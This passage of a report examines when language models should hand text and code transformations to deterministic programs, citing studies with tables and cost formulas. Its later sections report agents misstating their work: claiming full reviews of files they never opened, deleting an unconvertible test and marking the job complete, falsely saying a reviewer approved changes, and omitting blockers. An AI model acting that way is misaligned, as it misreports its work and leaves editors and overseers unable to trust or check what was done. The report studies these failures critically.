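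| Bounded edits | A small edit to one passage | Applies the edit, checks the result and undoes it if a check fails | A wrong edit passes every check |
| Split caseload | The new text, but only for cases the tool refuses | Handles the regular cases | An irregular case looks regular to the tool |

### The model extracts and a program writes

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that turns industrial log entries into structured summaries. In the prototype, the model wrote each summary in full as JSON, a common format for structured data. Every output was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, the agreement on which fields and values the receiving software will get.

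The engineers then identified which fields needed judgement. In the new version, the model chooses the summary section for each log entry and fills in only those fields. A program builds every record from the original log and adds the model's answers by matching entry identifiers. With this version, all the outputs had the right structure.

The model can no longer change a field that nobody asked it about, but it can still put an entry in the wrong section of a correctly structured summary. Microsoft's reported 100 percent compliance therefore doesn't show how many of the model's decisions were right.

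In legal consolidation, a program can check a record the model has extracted against both source texts. It can confirm that "£500" occurs in section 12(2) and that "£750" occurs in the amending act, which rules out an invented figure. But if the act contains several new penalties and the model picks the wrong one, the record will still pass. The check also can't catch an instruction the model overlooked, because there is no record to test. Counting the instructions in the act separately would help catch these omissions.

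*Document-to-Database* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rules of a database to find faulty extractions. A database can require, for example, that every payment belong to a known customer. When a record breaks a rule, the system repairs it or has the model check the document again. This process substantially reduced violations and made the databases more accurate than those of competing systems. But a value can satisfy every rule and still be wrong, and repeated repairs could push a model toward a value that fits the database better than the document.

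### The model writes a program

A model can also write a program that does the rewriting. Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Transform the Code, Code the Transforms*, tried this at Meta with changes to Python code. Their method has four steps:

1. The model sees three examples of code before and after the change and describes the change in words. It can revise the description up to ten times.
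2. It writes a program that makes the change by editing the syntax tree.
3. The system runs this program on ten examples, including the first three.
4. If the program crashes or gives a wrong result, the model explains what went wrong and tries again, up to 50 times.

The researchers tested 16 kinds of change, from deleting a pointless "+ 0" to replacing a loop with a library call. For comparison, they gave the same model, the largest version of Llama 3.1, ten examples and had it rewrite the code directly. The table shows precision, which here means the share of outputs that were exactly as expected.

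| Change | Direct rewriting | Generated program |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "+ 0" and "− 0" | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Remove unused variables | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Swap the branches of a negated condition | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Turn a loop with a condition into a list comprehension | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| All 16 changes | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The generated programs sometimes missed code they should have changed, so their recall was 0.99, compared with 1.00 for direct rewriting. Simple arithmetic changes took an average of 1.5 attempts, while optimizations such as replacing loops with library calls took 11.8.

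Smaller versions of Llama needed more attempts than the largest model, but their finished programs worked about as well. They were worse at rewriting text directly. Testing probably explains the difference, because it filters out bad programs before anyone uses them.

The comparison somewhat favours the programs, because the model could run and correct them but got no feedback when rewriting directly. Llama 3.1 is also an old model, and current ones would probably do much better at rewriting short Python functions directly. The 35-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of the difference today.

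The reviewing advantage doesn't depend on the model's age. The generated programs averaged 34 lines and the code they edited averaged 11, so by the fourth direct rewrite a reviewer would have read more lines than the program contains. Code that edits syntax trees is harder to read, but the reviewer can read and test it once, then run it on many inputs. The program runs without the model, so a new model version can't change the results.

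### Rules from a single example

Engineers often write short rules in a special language instead of full programs. Each rule has a search pattern and a replacement, with placeholders for the parts that vary. *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* (Allain, Blot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write such rules from one example of a change. It used three models (GPT-5.4, GPT-oss-120B and the small Llama 3.1 8B), three rule languages (Comby, Ast-Grep and GritQL), and six datasets with about 2,200 human edits to real Java and Python code.

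One of their examples corrects a common mistake in data science. A scaler is a tool that learns the typical range of some training data and then applies it to test data. The function `fit_transform` does both, so it shouldn't run on the test data. In simplified form, the rule replaces

`scaled_x_test = OBJECT.fit_transform(DATA)`

with

`scaled_x_test = OBJECT.transform(DATA)`

where `OBJECT` and `DATA` are placeholders. The rule misses the same mistake in a project that names its variable `test_scaled`. If a placeholder replaces the variable name too, the rule also changes the lines that process the training data, where `fit_transform` is correct. A single example doesn't show how general the rule should be, so the model has to guess or the user has to say.

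GPT-5.4's rules ran without errors in 68.2 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and the rule language. Of the rules that ran, 11.8 to 67.5 percent reproduced the human edit. Those rates are low given that the researchers tested each rule on the same example the model had written it from. The next table shows the results for Ast-Grep, the rule language that usually gave GPT-5.4 its highest match rate. The last column is the product of the other two.

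| Dataset | Rules that ran | Of those, matched the human edit | Approximate share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misused library functions (Python) | 93.0% | 67.5% | 63% |
| One-statement bug fixes (Java) | 85.6% | 62.5% | 54% |
| Function-level bug fixes (Java) | 78.4% | 49.4% | 39% |
| Function-level bug fixes (Python) | 82.6% | 54.1% | 45% |
| Moves to another library (Python) | 81.2% | 57.6% | 47% |
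| Moves to a newer language version (Java) | 73.3% | 51.5% | 38% |

Some results that differ from the human edit could still be valid. To check, Allain and colleagues ran the test suites that come with the two sets of function-level fixes. At most 17.9 percent of GPT-5.4's mismatched results passed in any rule language, so most of the mismatches in those datasets were real failures.

The models had one attempt at each rule and received no feedback on errors. Many rules failed to run for trivial reasons, such as a missing separator or an explanatory comment that the rule language doesn't allow. A loop like the one at Meta would probably fix most of these failures and some of the wrong edits.

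Allain and colleagues also searched the same dataset for other matches to the rules that had worked. Among GPT-5.4's Ast-Grep rules for one-statement fixes, 64 matched more than 20 times, but the median rule matched only once. More matches don't make a rule better. Llama 3.1 8B produced hundreds of Comby rules with several matches each, but when the researchers looked at them, many were far too general.

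The same danger is clearer in an older algorithm called anti-unification, which compares the code before and after a change and replaces everything the two have in common with placeholders. Placeholders made up as much as 62 percent of its patterns. Its Comby and GritQL rules almost always ran, but at best they reproduced only 36.4 percent of the human edits.

### When a rule moves to another project

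A rule is most useful when it also works on texts that its author never saw. *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) studies this with Java libraries. When a new version of a library renames or removes functions, every program that uses them fails to compile. Since they all break for the same reason, one repair program might fix them all.

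The researchers gave coding agents 157 such updates. Each agent had to write a program that edits the syntax tree, apply it to the broken project and rebuild the project. Afterwards, the researchers ran the repair program again by itself, in case the agent had also fixed something by hand. A repair counted only if the project compiled and passed its tests. These are the results with JavaParser, the simpler of two syntax-tree libraries in the study:

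| Model | Repair programs that compiled | Projects repaired | Repaired, out of all 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 148 (94.3%) | 29 | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 141 (89.8%) | 38 | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 85 (54.1%) | 2 | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 (53.5%) | 66 | 42.0% |

The study's headline figures, a compilation rate of 94.3 percent and a fix rate of 78.6 percent, come from different models, and the fix rate counts only the repair programs that compiled. The best model repaired 42 percent of all projects. DeepSeek wrote far more programs that compiled, but most of them changed the wrong code or missed some places that needed changing.

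Gemini's compilation rate, by contrast, was low because it often avoided the syntax-tree library and the researchers rejected those outputs. Some agents in the study imported the library but did the work with plain text replacement. Others edited the project's files directly, which fixes that project but produces nothing that can be reused on others.

Next, Reyes and colleagues ran 16 of Gemini's successful repair programs, unchanged, on 129 other projects that the same updates had broken. The programs repaired 43 of the projects, or a third. Seven of the 16 didn't repair any.

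Of the 86 failures, 72 occurred because the program ran normally but found nothing to change. In one update, for example, a class named `Constructor` began to require an extra argument. An agent wrote a program that adds it wherever the code calls `Constructor()` with empty brackets. That was enough for the original project, but the program would change nothing in a project that already passes another argument.

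The other 14 failures came from a repair program that matched too much. A library had moved its annotations (labels attached to code) from the package `javax.annotation` to `jakarta.annotation`. The program renamed them all, including `@Nullable`, which looks related but comes from a different source and doesn't exist in the new package. This caused a new compilation error in 14 of 15 projects. A similar renaming in a validation library worked in 16 of 20 projects, because nearly all of them used the library the same way.

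The researchers suggest showing the agent several broken projects, or a full list of what changed in the library, so that it sees more than one way of using the old version. For amendments, this would mean testing a rule on several differently drafted acts before relying on it.

All 86 failures were easy to notice because the projects still didn't compile. A statute has no compiler, so a tool that amends one should stop whenever a rule matches more or fewer times than expected.

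### Programs that write sentences

Models can also write programs that produce ordinary prose, as long as the facts are available as data. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025), a program given a small set of facts, such as (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) and (Chopin, birth year, 1810), should write "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland."

Five model agents built each program. One designed it, one wrote its functions and another wrote the tests. A fourth ran the program and had a model judge the sentences it produced, and a fifth decided what to fix. The finished Python programs averaged 168 lines and ran without a model.

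Six experts checked 100 texts produced by programs that GPT-4.1 had written and 100 texts that Llama 3.3 70B had generated directly. They found no unsupported facts in the programs' texts. Of Llama's texts, 5 percent had major unsupported facts and 7 percent had minor ones, such as a misspelled name. Each method left out a fact in 6 percent of its texts.

Zero errors in 100 texts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 percent. A model judge that read the full test set flagged additions in 2.9 percent of the programs' texts and 4.4 percent of Llama's. GPT-4.1, a stronger model than Llama, wrote the programs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a program. When Llama wrote the programs itself, it did no better on this test than when it wrote the texts directly. The judge flagged additions in 4.9 percent of the programs' texts, compared with 4.4 percent of Llama's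 direct output, and omissions in 12.6 percent, compared with 8.0 percent.

The programs were much easier to inspect and repair than a language model, which has no line of code that produces a particular word. Lango and Dušek highlighted one word in each of 25 texts and asked two software engineers to find the line of code that had produced it. The engineers succeeded every time and took 9.6 seconds on average. They also corrected every omission that the experts had found, usually within five minutes.

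The programs ran without errors on the original test set, but several crashed on other datasets with dates in an unexpected format. A crash at least reveals the problem, which a misread date would not.

The programs were also much faster, processing the whole test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while Llama took about an hour and three-quarters on a graphics chip.

### The model proposes small edits

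Writing a program for a one-time change may take longer than making the change. Instead, the model can propose an edit to one passage, and a program can apply it. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) uses this approach for scientific papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language that compiles to PDF.

With PatchWrite, the model receives the paper with numbered lines and may replace one block of at most 40 lines. The tool applies the edit to a copy, compiles it, and checks the compiler's log for serious errors, because the compiler often produces a PDF even after one. It also checks that every citation exists in the paper's bibliography or records and that every experimental number appears in the laboratory log. If any check fails, the tool rolls back to the last good version.

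Yang's main example is a short paper with a wrong accuracy figure in the results and the sentence "The encoder uses 12 layers" in the methods. Rewriting the whole text corrects the figure but also changes 12 layers to 16, while a bounded edit changes only the figure. Both versions compile, so counting successful compilations wouldn't reveal the new error.

In the main test, bounded edits preserved the sentence about the layers in all 192 cases, and whole-block rewriting preserved it in none. However, no model took part. One script supplied the correct edits, and another rewrote the whole block and always changed 12 to 16. The test confirms that the program applies edits and rolls them back as intended, but it doesn't show how often a real model would damage the rest of a section.

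Yang then had models propose the edits. PatchWrite accepted 75 percent of the edits from Qwen3.7-plus. It rejected the rest because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the edit format doesn't allow. After Yang told the model to turn such lines into comments instead, PatchWrite accepted every edit. With the same instructions, it accepted 87.5 percent of the edits from a second model, Kimi K2.6, and most of the rejected edits had a different fault.

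Under the new instructions, 84.9 percent of Qwen's accepted edits counted as successful repairs. Most of the others were harmless edits in which the model had commented out the faulty command, as instructed. They failed Yang's strict test because the command's text was still in the file.

One accepted edit from the first run is more worrying. The model replaced an invented citation with a real one from the same bibliography that belonged to a different sentence. The check confirmed only that the source existed, just as a codebook lookup confirms only that a clinical code exists.

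In Yang's system, if the model doesn't produce a valid edit or a check fails, the software that contains PatchWrite goes back to rewriting the whole section so that the job can finish. This brings back the risk that bounded edits are meant to remove. For a statute, it would be safer to stop and ask an editor.

The evidence is also narrow. The 24 papers were a few lines long, Yang planted all eight types of fault, and each model had one attempt per case. Yang is affiliated with the company that uses PatchWrite in its product. Making small edits with checks and rollback is a sound idea, but its benefit for long documents with natural errors has not been measured.

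### Word and Excel files

A bounded edit is simple in a plain text file. Word and Excel files contain much more than the visible text, so even a correct change to the text can damage the file.

A modern Word file is a compressed folder of XML files. Word divides each paragraph into runs, which are stretches of text with the same formatting. If "500" is bold and the pound sign isn't, the two are in separate runs, and a program that searches one run at a time won't find "£500". A program that joins the runs will find it but may lose the bold type. Tracked changes cause another problem, because the file keeps the deleted words next to the new ones. A program that doesn't check which words were deleted can read both the old and new penalties as current text.

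Excel files have hidden connections between cells. If a program inserts a row without updating the formulas, a total may leave out the last entry. If a model replaces a formula with its current value, the sheet looks the same but won't update when someone changes the inputs.

Some systems convert the file to plain text, have the model edit the text, and convert it back. This can remove comments, footnotes, automatic numbering and cross-references. Comparing the visible words in the original and edited files wouldn't reveal most of these losses. A safer check also compares the files' underlying structure and allows changes only in the parts that the edit should affect.

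### The tool takes the regular cases

A deterministic tool can handle every case that fits its rules and pass the rest to a model. Bloomberg did something similar, using a rule-based generator to convert build files that already followed a company standard. This split works only if the tool rejects cases it can't handle, because a tool that leaves unfamiliar text unchanged will never pass it to the model.

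The cases left for the model are harder than average, so its error rate on them will be higher than its overall rate. Suppose an office has 1,000 amendments, of which 800 are regular. The model gets 1 percent of the regular ones wrong and 11 percent of the other 200, for an overall error rate of 3 percent. The tool gets 0.1 percent of the regular ones wrong.

| | Expected errors in the 800 regular cases | Expected errors in the other 200 | Total |
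|---|---|---|---|
| Model does everything | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Tool takes the regular cases | about 1 | 22 | about 23 |

The split reduces the number of errors by only about a quarter. Its larger benefit is that nearly all the remaining errors are in 200 amendments that the office can identify. Editors who read those 200 carefully could find 22 of the 23 errors. If the model did everything, they would have to read all 1,000 amendments to find all 30 errors.

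The weak point is deciding which cases are regular. An amendment may match a rule exactly and still need different treatment, for example because another act changes the same subsection on the same day. The tool then produces a wrong text without warning, and the text is grouped with the regular cases, which editors read least. Checking a small random sample of these cases is a sensible precaution.

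### Accuracy and yield

Many systems add checks to a model's output, such as taking a vote among several models or having one model review and correct its own work. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, published in November 2026, compares six such layers. Voting and self-correction identified doubtful records, which the system then withheld, but they did not correct wrong records. Replacing a generation step with a deterministic lookup improved reliability more.

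Two measures describe this difference. Accuracy is the share of released records that are right. Yield is the share of all records that the system both releases and gets right:

yield = accuracy × share of records released

Suppose a model processes 1,000 records and gets 900 right. A vote then withholds 150 records, 80 wrong and 70 right. Suppose instead that a lookup table replaces one step and corrects 50 of the wrong records.

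| | Released | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| With voting | 850 | 830 | 20 | 97.6% | 83% |
| With a lookup | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% | 95% |

Voting is the most accurate option, but it delivers fewer correct records than the model alone. Accuracy doesn't show this loss, so InfoQ recommends tracking yield. Where mistakes can do serious harm, an office may still reasonably accept a lower yield, since voting releases 20 wrong records in this example and the lookup releases 50. The office could also use both voting and the lookup.

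A lookup can correct a record because it supplies information that the model lacked or got wrong, such as the official identifier of a statute. Voting only adds more model outputs, so if most of the models make the same mistake, the wrong answer wins. Neither method can recover a fact that the model failed to extract. InfoQ found that this first extraction limited the pipeline's yield and advises improving it before adding more checks.

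Accuracy can be misleading without yield, as the company micro1's benchmark on long documents shows. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.2 percent of the extracted values right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 91.7 percent. But they finished only 112 and 116 of the 225 documents, respectively, mostly the shorter ones, and the accuracy figures cover only the finished documents. Counted by document, neither model could have a yield much above 50 percent.

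The more records a system withholds, the more work is left for people. Honnibal (2026), in *Quickly creating NER data with Vibe NLP*, describes one way to reduce that work when marking names in texts. Several small models label each text, an algorithm combines their answers, and rules written by a coding agent correct common mistakes. People then answer yes-or-no questions and review only what remains uncertain. Honnibal, whose company sells the tools for this, reports that the method produced better data than a much more expensive commercial model. Errors that all the small models make could still go uncorrected.

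## Do AI assistants use tools when they should?

At Bloomberg and Thomson Reuters, engineers decided in advance which steps a program would do. An AI assistant with tools makes this choice itself, often several times in one task. To test how well models choose, Laban and colleagues repeated the DELEGATE-52 relays, in which even the best models had lost about a quarter of the content over 20 edits. This time, four models could read files, write files and run Python code, so they could have changed a document with a few lines of code instead of regenerating it. All four scored lower than they had without tools.

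| Model | Final score without tools | Final score with tools | Edits made only by running code | Edits made only by writing files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 45% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 15% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 10% | 75% |

The average drop was about 6 points. A model that writes a file still generates the new text token by token, and the tool only saves it, so the model can still miscopy it. The two models that ran code most often lost about 3 points each, while the other two lost 8 or 9. That fits the idea that running code protects a document, but four models from one company aren't enough to establish it, because the newer ones are also better at most other things.

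Laban and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop. The models made between 7 and 12 tool calls per task and had to read two to five times as much text, and models tend to do worse as their input grows. They had also left out tasks that a short program could complete by itself, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Splitting a ledger by expense category, for example, requires a judgement about each entry. But a model can make those judgements and use code to move the entries, and the set-up allowed this.

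### Was the test fair to tools?

In a Hacker News discussion of the paper by Laban and colleagues, the programmer Simon Willison objected that the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, was too basic. A model that reads a whole file and then writes a whole file still has to regenerate all the text, which is as risky as working without tools. Modern coding agents have commands that replace one passage or insert a few lines, which Willison considers essential for avoiding such rewrites. The models could have made the same kinds of edits with Python code, but the prompt let them work "programmatically or directly by writing files", whichever they found more effective.

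The objection is good, and the researchers largely accept it. Their paper describes the harness as far from state of the art, and Microsoft later warned against treating it as representative of production systems. Better tools made a large difference in the Thomson Reuters test on American bills, but that was a different task, so it doesn't show how much they would improve the DELEGATE-52 scores. The DELEGATE-52 experiment does show that a model with access to code will not necessarily use it to protect the text.

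Using code isn't automatically safe either. Another participant in the same discussion described someone who had used a model to update the comment at the top of each file in a project. The model wrote a program that did this but also changed every line ending in every file. This is only an anecdote, but comparing the new files with the old ones would catch this kind of fault immediately.

### How a model comes to call a tool

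A language model can only generate text, so a tool call is also text. The developer lists the available tools in the prompt, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each. If the model generates a call in the right format, such as `replace("12(2)", "£500", "£750")`, the software running the model runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. Whether the model generates a call depends on token probabilities, like the rest of its output.

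Descriptions and instructions change those probabilities. A developer who wants an assistant to consolidate statutes could tell it never to rewrite a whole section. Giving the assistant a tool that replaces a passage, and no tool that writes whole files, is more dependable. The assistant then has no way to save a rewritten statute, and the tool can reject an edit if the text to be replaced doesn't occur exactly once.

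Training also affects how readily a model calls tools. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. If the grader looks only at the final document, a model that regenerates the whole file and happens to copy it correctly earns the same reward as one that uses a tool to replace a single figure. Training will then favour the tool only if copying errors are common enough in the practice tasks, and the grader is strict enough, to lower the score for regenerating the file.

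Laban and colleagues suggest using DELEGATE-52's 52 domains as training environments, since each already has a program that detects lost content. They warn that a badly designed reward could teach a model to leave the document unchanged, or to keep a copy of the original in its output so that the edit is easy to undo. They therefore recommend rewarding the model for both preserving content and following the instruction.

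### Unnecessary calls

Most recent research on when models call tools concerns unnecessary calls rather than missed ones. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark with three levels of difficulty. Without a tool, most models reliably solve the easy tasks, sometimes solve the medium ones, and can't solve the hard ones. The paper finds that agents tend to call tools indiscriminately, even when they could answer directly.

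The models seem to contain the information needed for a better decision, but their behaviour made poor use of it. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether a task needs a tool. Given one task that needs a tool and one that doesn't, the probe would rank the first as more likely to need it more than 90 percent of the time.

*To Call or Not to Call* (2026), subtitled *Diagnosing Intrinsic Over-Calling Bias in LLM Agents*, offers an explanation. Its six models usually made a call when one was required, but they often made one when it wasn't, for example when the user hadn't supplied the information that the tool needed. The researchers propose that the decision works roughly like this:

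call the tool if c − n + b > 0

Here c and n are the strengths of the internal signals for and against a call, and b is a constant that doesn't depend on the task. If b is positive, the model calls the tool even when the two signals are equal. Cancelling b raised accuracy on cases that needed no call by 4 to 17 percentage points in five of the six models. It had little effect on cases that needed one.

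A separate framework with the same main title, *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), distinguishes whether a task needs a tool from whether calling the tool would help. A model may be unable to answer alone and still get no help from the tool. For example, a program that reads a statute from a badly scanned PDF can return text so inaccurate that the model would do better without it. Across seven models, two kinds of tool and six tasks, the researchers found that some calls did not help or did harm, and that the models misjudged both need and usefulness. They trained small estimators on the models' internal states to judge both instead. Estimating need improved the use of a limited number of calls, but estimating usefulness helped less.

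These studies treat an unnecessary call as an error because it wastes time and money. In legal consolidation, a missing check should count as a worse error than a needless one, because it can leave the wrong penalty in the statute, while a needless check takes only a few seconds. Training a model to make fewer calls could do harm here. On When2Tool's hard tasks, the methods that reduced calls lost a lot of accuracy for each call they avoided.

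In DELEGATE-52, the models called tools about ten times per task, but they often chose the tool that saves a rewritten file, so counting calls would also have been misleading there. For text transformation, it is more useful to measure how much of the final text a program copied and how much the model generated.

### Long chains of exact steps

Some transformations require many steps, each dependent on the exact result of the last. Suppose 20 successive amending acts each insert or repeal a section of a statute and renumber the rest. To find the current number of the original section 40, an assistant has to apply all 20 changes in order, and one mistake makes every later number wrong.

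Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured how long models can keep doing this without a tool. In their main test, a model gets a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and a target order, and has to list swaps of neighbouring items that put the row in that order. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. A program applies the model's swaps and accepts the answer only if the final order matches the target.

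GPT-4o solved 78 percent of puzzles at depth 10, 34 percent at depth 30 and fewer than 10 percent beyond depth 50. A constant error rate per step would have produced a slower decline. Guo and colleagues instead fitted a rate that rises with each step:

e(d) = 0.02 + 0.001d

At step d, e(d) is the chance of a new error if everything before it was right. It is about 2 percent at the start and 5 percent at step 30. The chance of getting through m steps without an error is then at most

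exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1))

| Steps | Success if the error rate stayed at 2% | Success with the rising rate | GPT-4o's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 77% | 78% |
| 22 | 64% | 50% | about 50% |
| 30 | 55% | 34% | 34% |

The close match is expected because the researchers chose the two constants to fit these data. They define the deterministic horizon as the depth at which accuracy falls to 50 percent. It ranged from 19 to 31 steps across the 12 models they tested.

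High-stakes work needs a tool that is right far more than half the time, so the horizon is much shorter. For 95 percent reliability, the same formula gives GPT-4o a horizon of about 2.4 steps. For 99 percent, the horizon is less than one step, because even a single swap fails about 2 percent of the time.

The researchers then gave the models a program that solves such puzzles exactly in under a tenth of a second. On puzzles deeper than 20 steps, accuracy rose from 17–42 percent, depending on the model, to 76–94 percent. The remaining failures came from the exchange between model and tool, such as a badly formatted request or an error in copying the answer. An assistant can corrupt a tool's output when copying it into a reply, which is a good reason to have the program write the final file.

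Other remedies helped much less. Encouraging the models to reason longer added about one point. Telling them the smallest number of swaps added 3.6 to 6.9 points. Training a small model on 5,000 solved puzzles added 0.9 points, although that experiment was too limited to show what more training could do.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of ordinary tools, because the solver handled the whole problem and never made a mistake. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would very likely manage many more steps. Guo and colleagues argue that the limit arises because a model's attention spreads over its own output as that output grows, but their evidence is a correlation, and the effect they measured explains only about 11 percent of the rise in errors. Models with the solver were more accurate than unaided models at every depth tested. This result matters most for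 an assistant, and it doesn't depend on the theory or the exact horizon.

### Answers about files that never arrived

A person who delegates a transformation also relies on the assistant's account of what it did. That account can be wrong if the model never received the full text. An upload can fail, a scanned PDF may contain no readable text, and the software running the model can cut off a long file at a size limit. Often the model receives an empty or shortened input with no error message, and it can still generate a plausible answer from the file's name and the user's question.

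OpenAI tested whether its models would answer questions about images after the images had been removed. Its o3 model still answered confidently 86.7 percent of the time, while the later GPT-5 did so 9 percent of the time. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay that Claude wrote, reports these figures. It also cites an outside test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing an impossible coding task in 29 percent of samples, so the improvement has not extended to every kind of false report.

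Grading can encourage such answers. If "I can't read this file" scores zero and a guess sometimes scores a point, a model scores best by always guessing. The same essay quotes OpenAI's results for two small models on factual questions. One got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer 52 percent. The other got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined 1 percent. Ranking them by right answers alone would put the second model slightly ahead, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

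### Reports of work that didn't happen

Assistants also overstate how much they have read. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 current agents to review large collections of code or documents, then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those, it didn't tell the user. This means more than half of all runs ended with an incomplete review that the user wasn't told about. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with misleading reports as in runs where they had opened every file. Letting an agent divide the work among subagents increased the number of files opened but did not make the reports more honest.

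*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which Claude Fable 5 wrote that it had read "the full service source", but it had opened 41 of 100 files and read 42 percent of the lines. It reported none of the four planted defects.

Serious cases are much rarer in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of them. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests, deleted a test it couldn't convert and then marked the conversion as complete. Other agents falsely reported that a review agent had approved their changes. The rate is far lower than in the review experiment, partly because Zhang counted only severe cases and because many coding sessions don't involve reading a hundred files. Checking a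 consolidated statute against a folder of amending acts looks more like the review experiment.

A false report of a check can do more damage than no report. If an assistant falsely says it compared all 200 sections with the old text, an editor has little reason to repeat the comparison, and an error that a program would have found in a second can reach publication.

It is fairly clear how an agent can report conflicting tool results honestly. *AgentDecept* (2026) includes a task where an agent must set up a monthly subscription. The tool's response labels the membership as monthly, but a warning mentions a yearly charge of $140, and the account history confirms it. An honest agent would report that the account exists and that the billing period is unresolved, and explain why. The benchmark doesn't treat an agent as deceptive for relying on false information it couldn't detect. By the same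 standard, an assistant that makes nine of ten ordered amendments to a statute should name the one that failed, even if the statute looks finished.

### Newer models and the obstacles they leave out

Better models don't always give better accounts of their work. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

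OpenAI treats this as a safety problem. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers it under the name "Blocker Deception", and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has related tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". Such tests may make models look better than they are, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores from one model to the next mean developers are losing ground. That is hard to verify, but a model that recognizes tests could well be more careful during them than in ordinary use.

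The improvement in Codex suggests that an office should explicitly ask the assistant to report obstacles, for example by requiring a list of every file it couldn't open and every instruction it didn't carry out. The office doesn't have to rely on the answer, because the harness can log each file the assistant opens and each command it runs, and a program can attach that log to the report, much as the essay by Claude recommends. An editor would then see at once that an assistant had opened only 41 of 100 files. However, the log can't show how carefully the assistant used what it read. In the security audit, the agent had opened the file containing one of the four planted defects, and it missed that defect too.

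## When should an assistant hand the work to a tool?

A log shows which tools an assistant used, but not whether it chose well. Six questions settle most cases.

1. Can someone state the rule in full? "Replace '£500' with '£750' in section 12(2)" is complete. "Code the main reason for admission" leaves the hard part to judgement.
2. Does a tool cover the cases? A clear rule can still fail on messy input. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, tried to extract fields such as the date and total from 5,680 invoices with poor scans and varied layouts. Search patterns alone got 20.3 percent of the key fields right, and a language model got 80.0 percent.
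3. How many cases are there? Someone has to pay for a new tool before it handles its first case.
4. Must untouched text stay identical? Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, describe an assistant that changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as asked, but dropped the condition that the invoice had to be compliant.
5. Will a person or a program catch an error before anyone uses the text?
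6. What does an uncaught error cost?

If nobody can state the rule, a model or a person has to make the judgement, and the assistant should give a tool only the lookups, copying and checks. If the rule is complete and an existing tool covers the case, the assistant should run the tool even for a single item, because there is nothing to build. If untouched text must stay identical, a program should copy it, even when a model or a person decides what to change. The number of cases, the chance of catching an error and the harm from missing one matter most when someone has to decide whether to build a new tool.

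When every step of a task follows a fixed rule, an assistant may not be needed at all. *Doing Less with More* (Garimella, Srivastava and Sheth, 2026) compared ways of evaluating 1,000 arithmetic expressions. A direct call to Python got them all right in 7 milliseconds. The best model working alone got 92.9 percent right. The best model with calculator tools got 99.9 percent right but took almost two hours. One small model's accuracy fell from 74 to 21 percent when it was given the tools, because it misused them. Nearly all the models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones would use a calculator much more reliably. They would still add time and expense to a job that Python does perfectly.

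### What each item costs

A simple formula combines the error rate, the checks and the damage:

cost per item = running cost + p × [d × repair cost + (1 − d) × loss]

Here p is the share of items with an error, and d is the share of those errors that someone catches before use. A caught error only needs to be repaired, while an uncaught one causes the full loss.

The following figures are invented. Repairing an error costs €20, and an uncaught error costs €5,000. With direct generation, the model gets 2 percent of items wrong, checks catch 90 percent of the errors, and running the model costs €0.10 per item:

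0.10 + 0.02 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5,000) = €10.46

A rule-based tool covers 93 percent of the items, and running it costs almost nothing. People do the other 7 percent by hand at €30 each, without errors. The tool gets 0.1 percent of its items wrong, but checks catch only half of those errors because editors look less closely at its output:

0.07 × 30 + 0.93 × 0.001 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5,000) = €4.43

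The tool saves about €6.03 per item, so dividing its building cost by that saving gives the number of items at which it pays for itself.

| Method | Cost per item | Cost to build | Cheaper than €10.46 per item above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation, 90% of errors caught | €10.46 | – | – |
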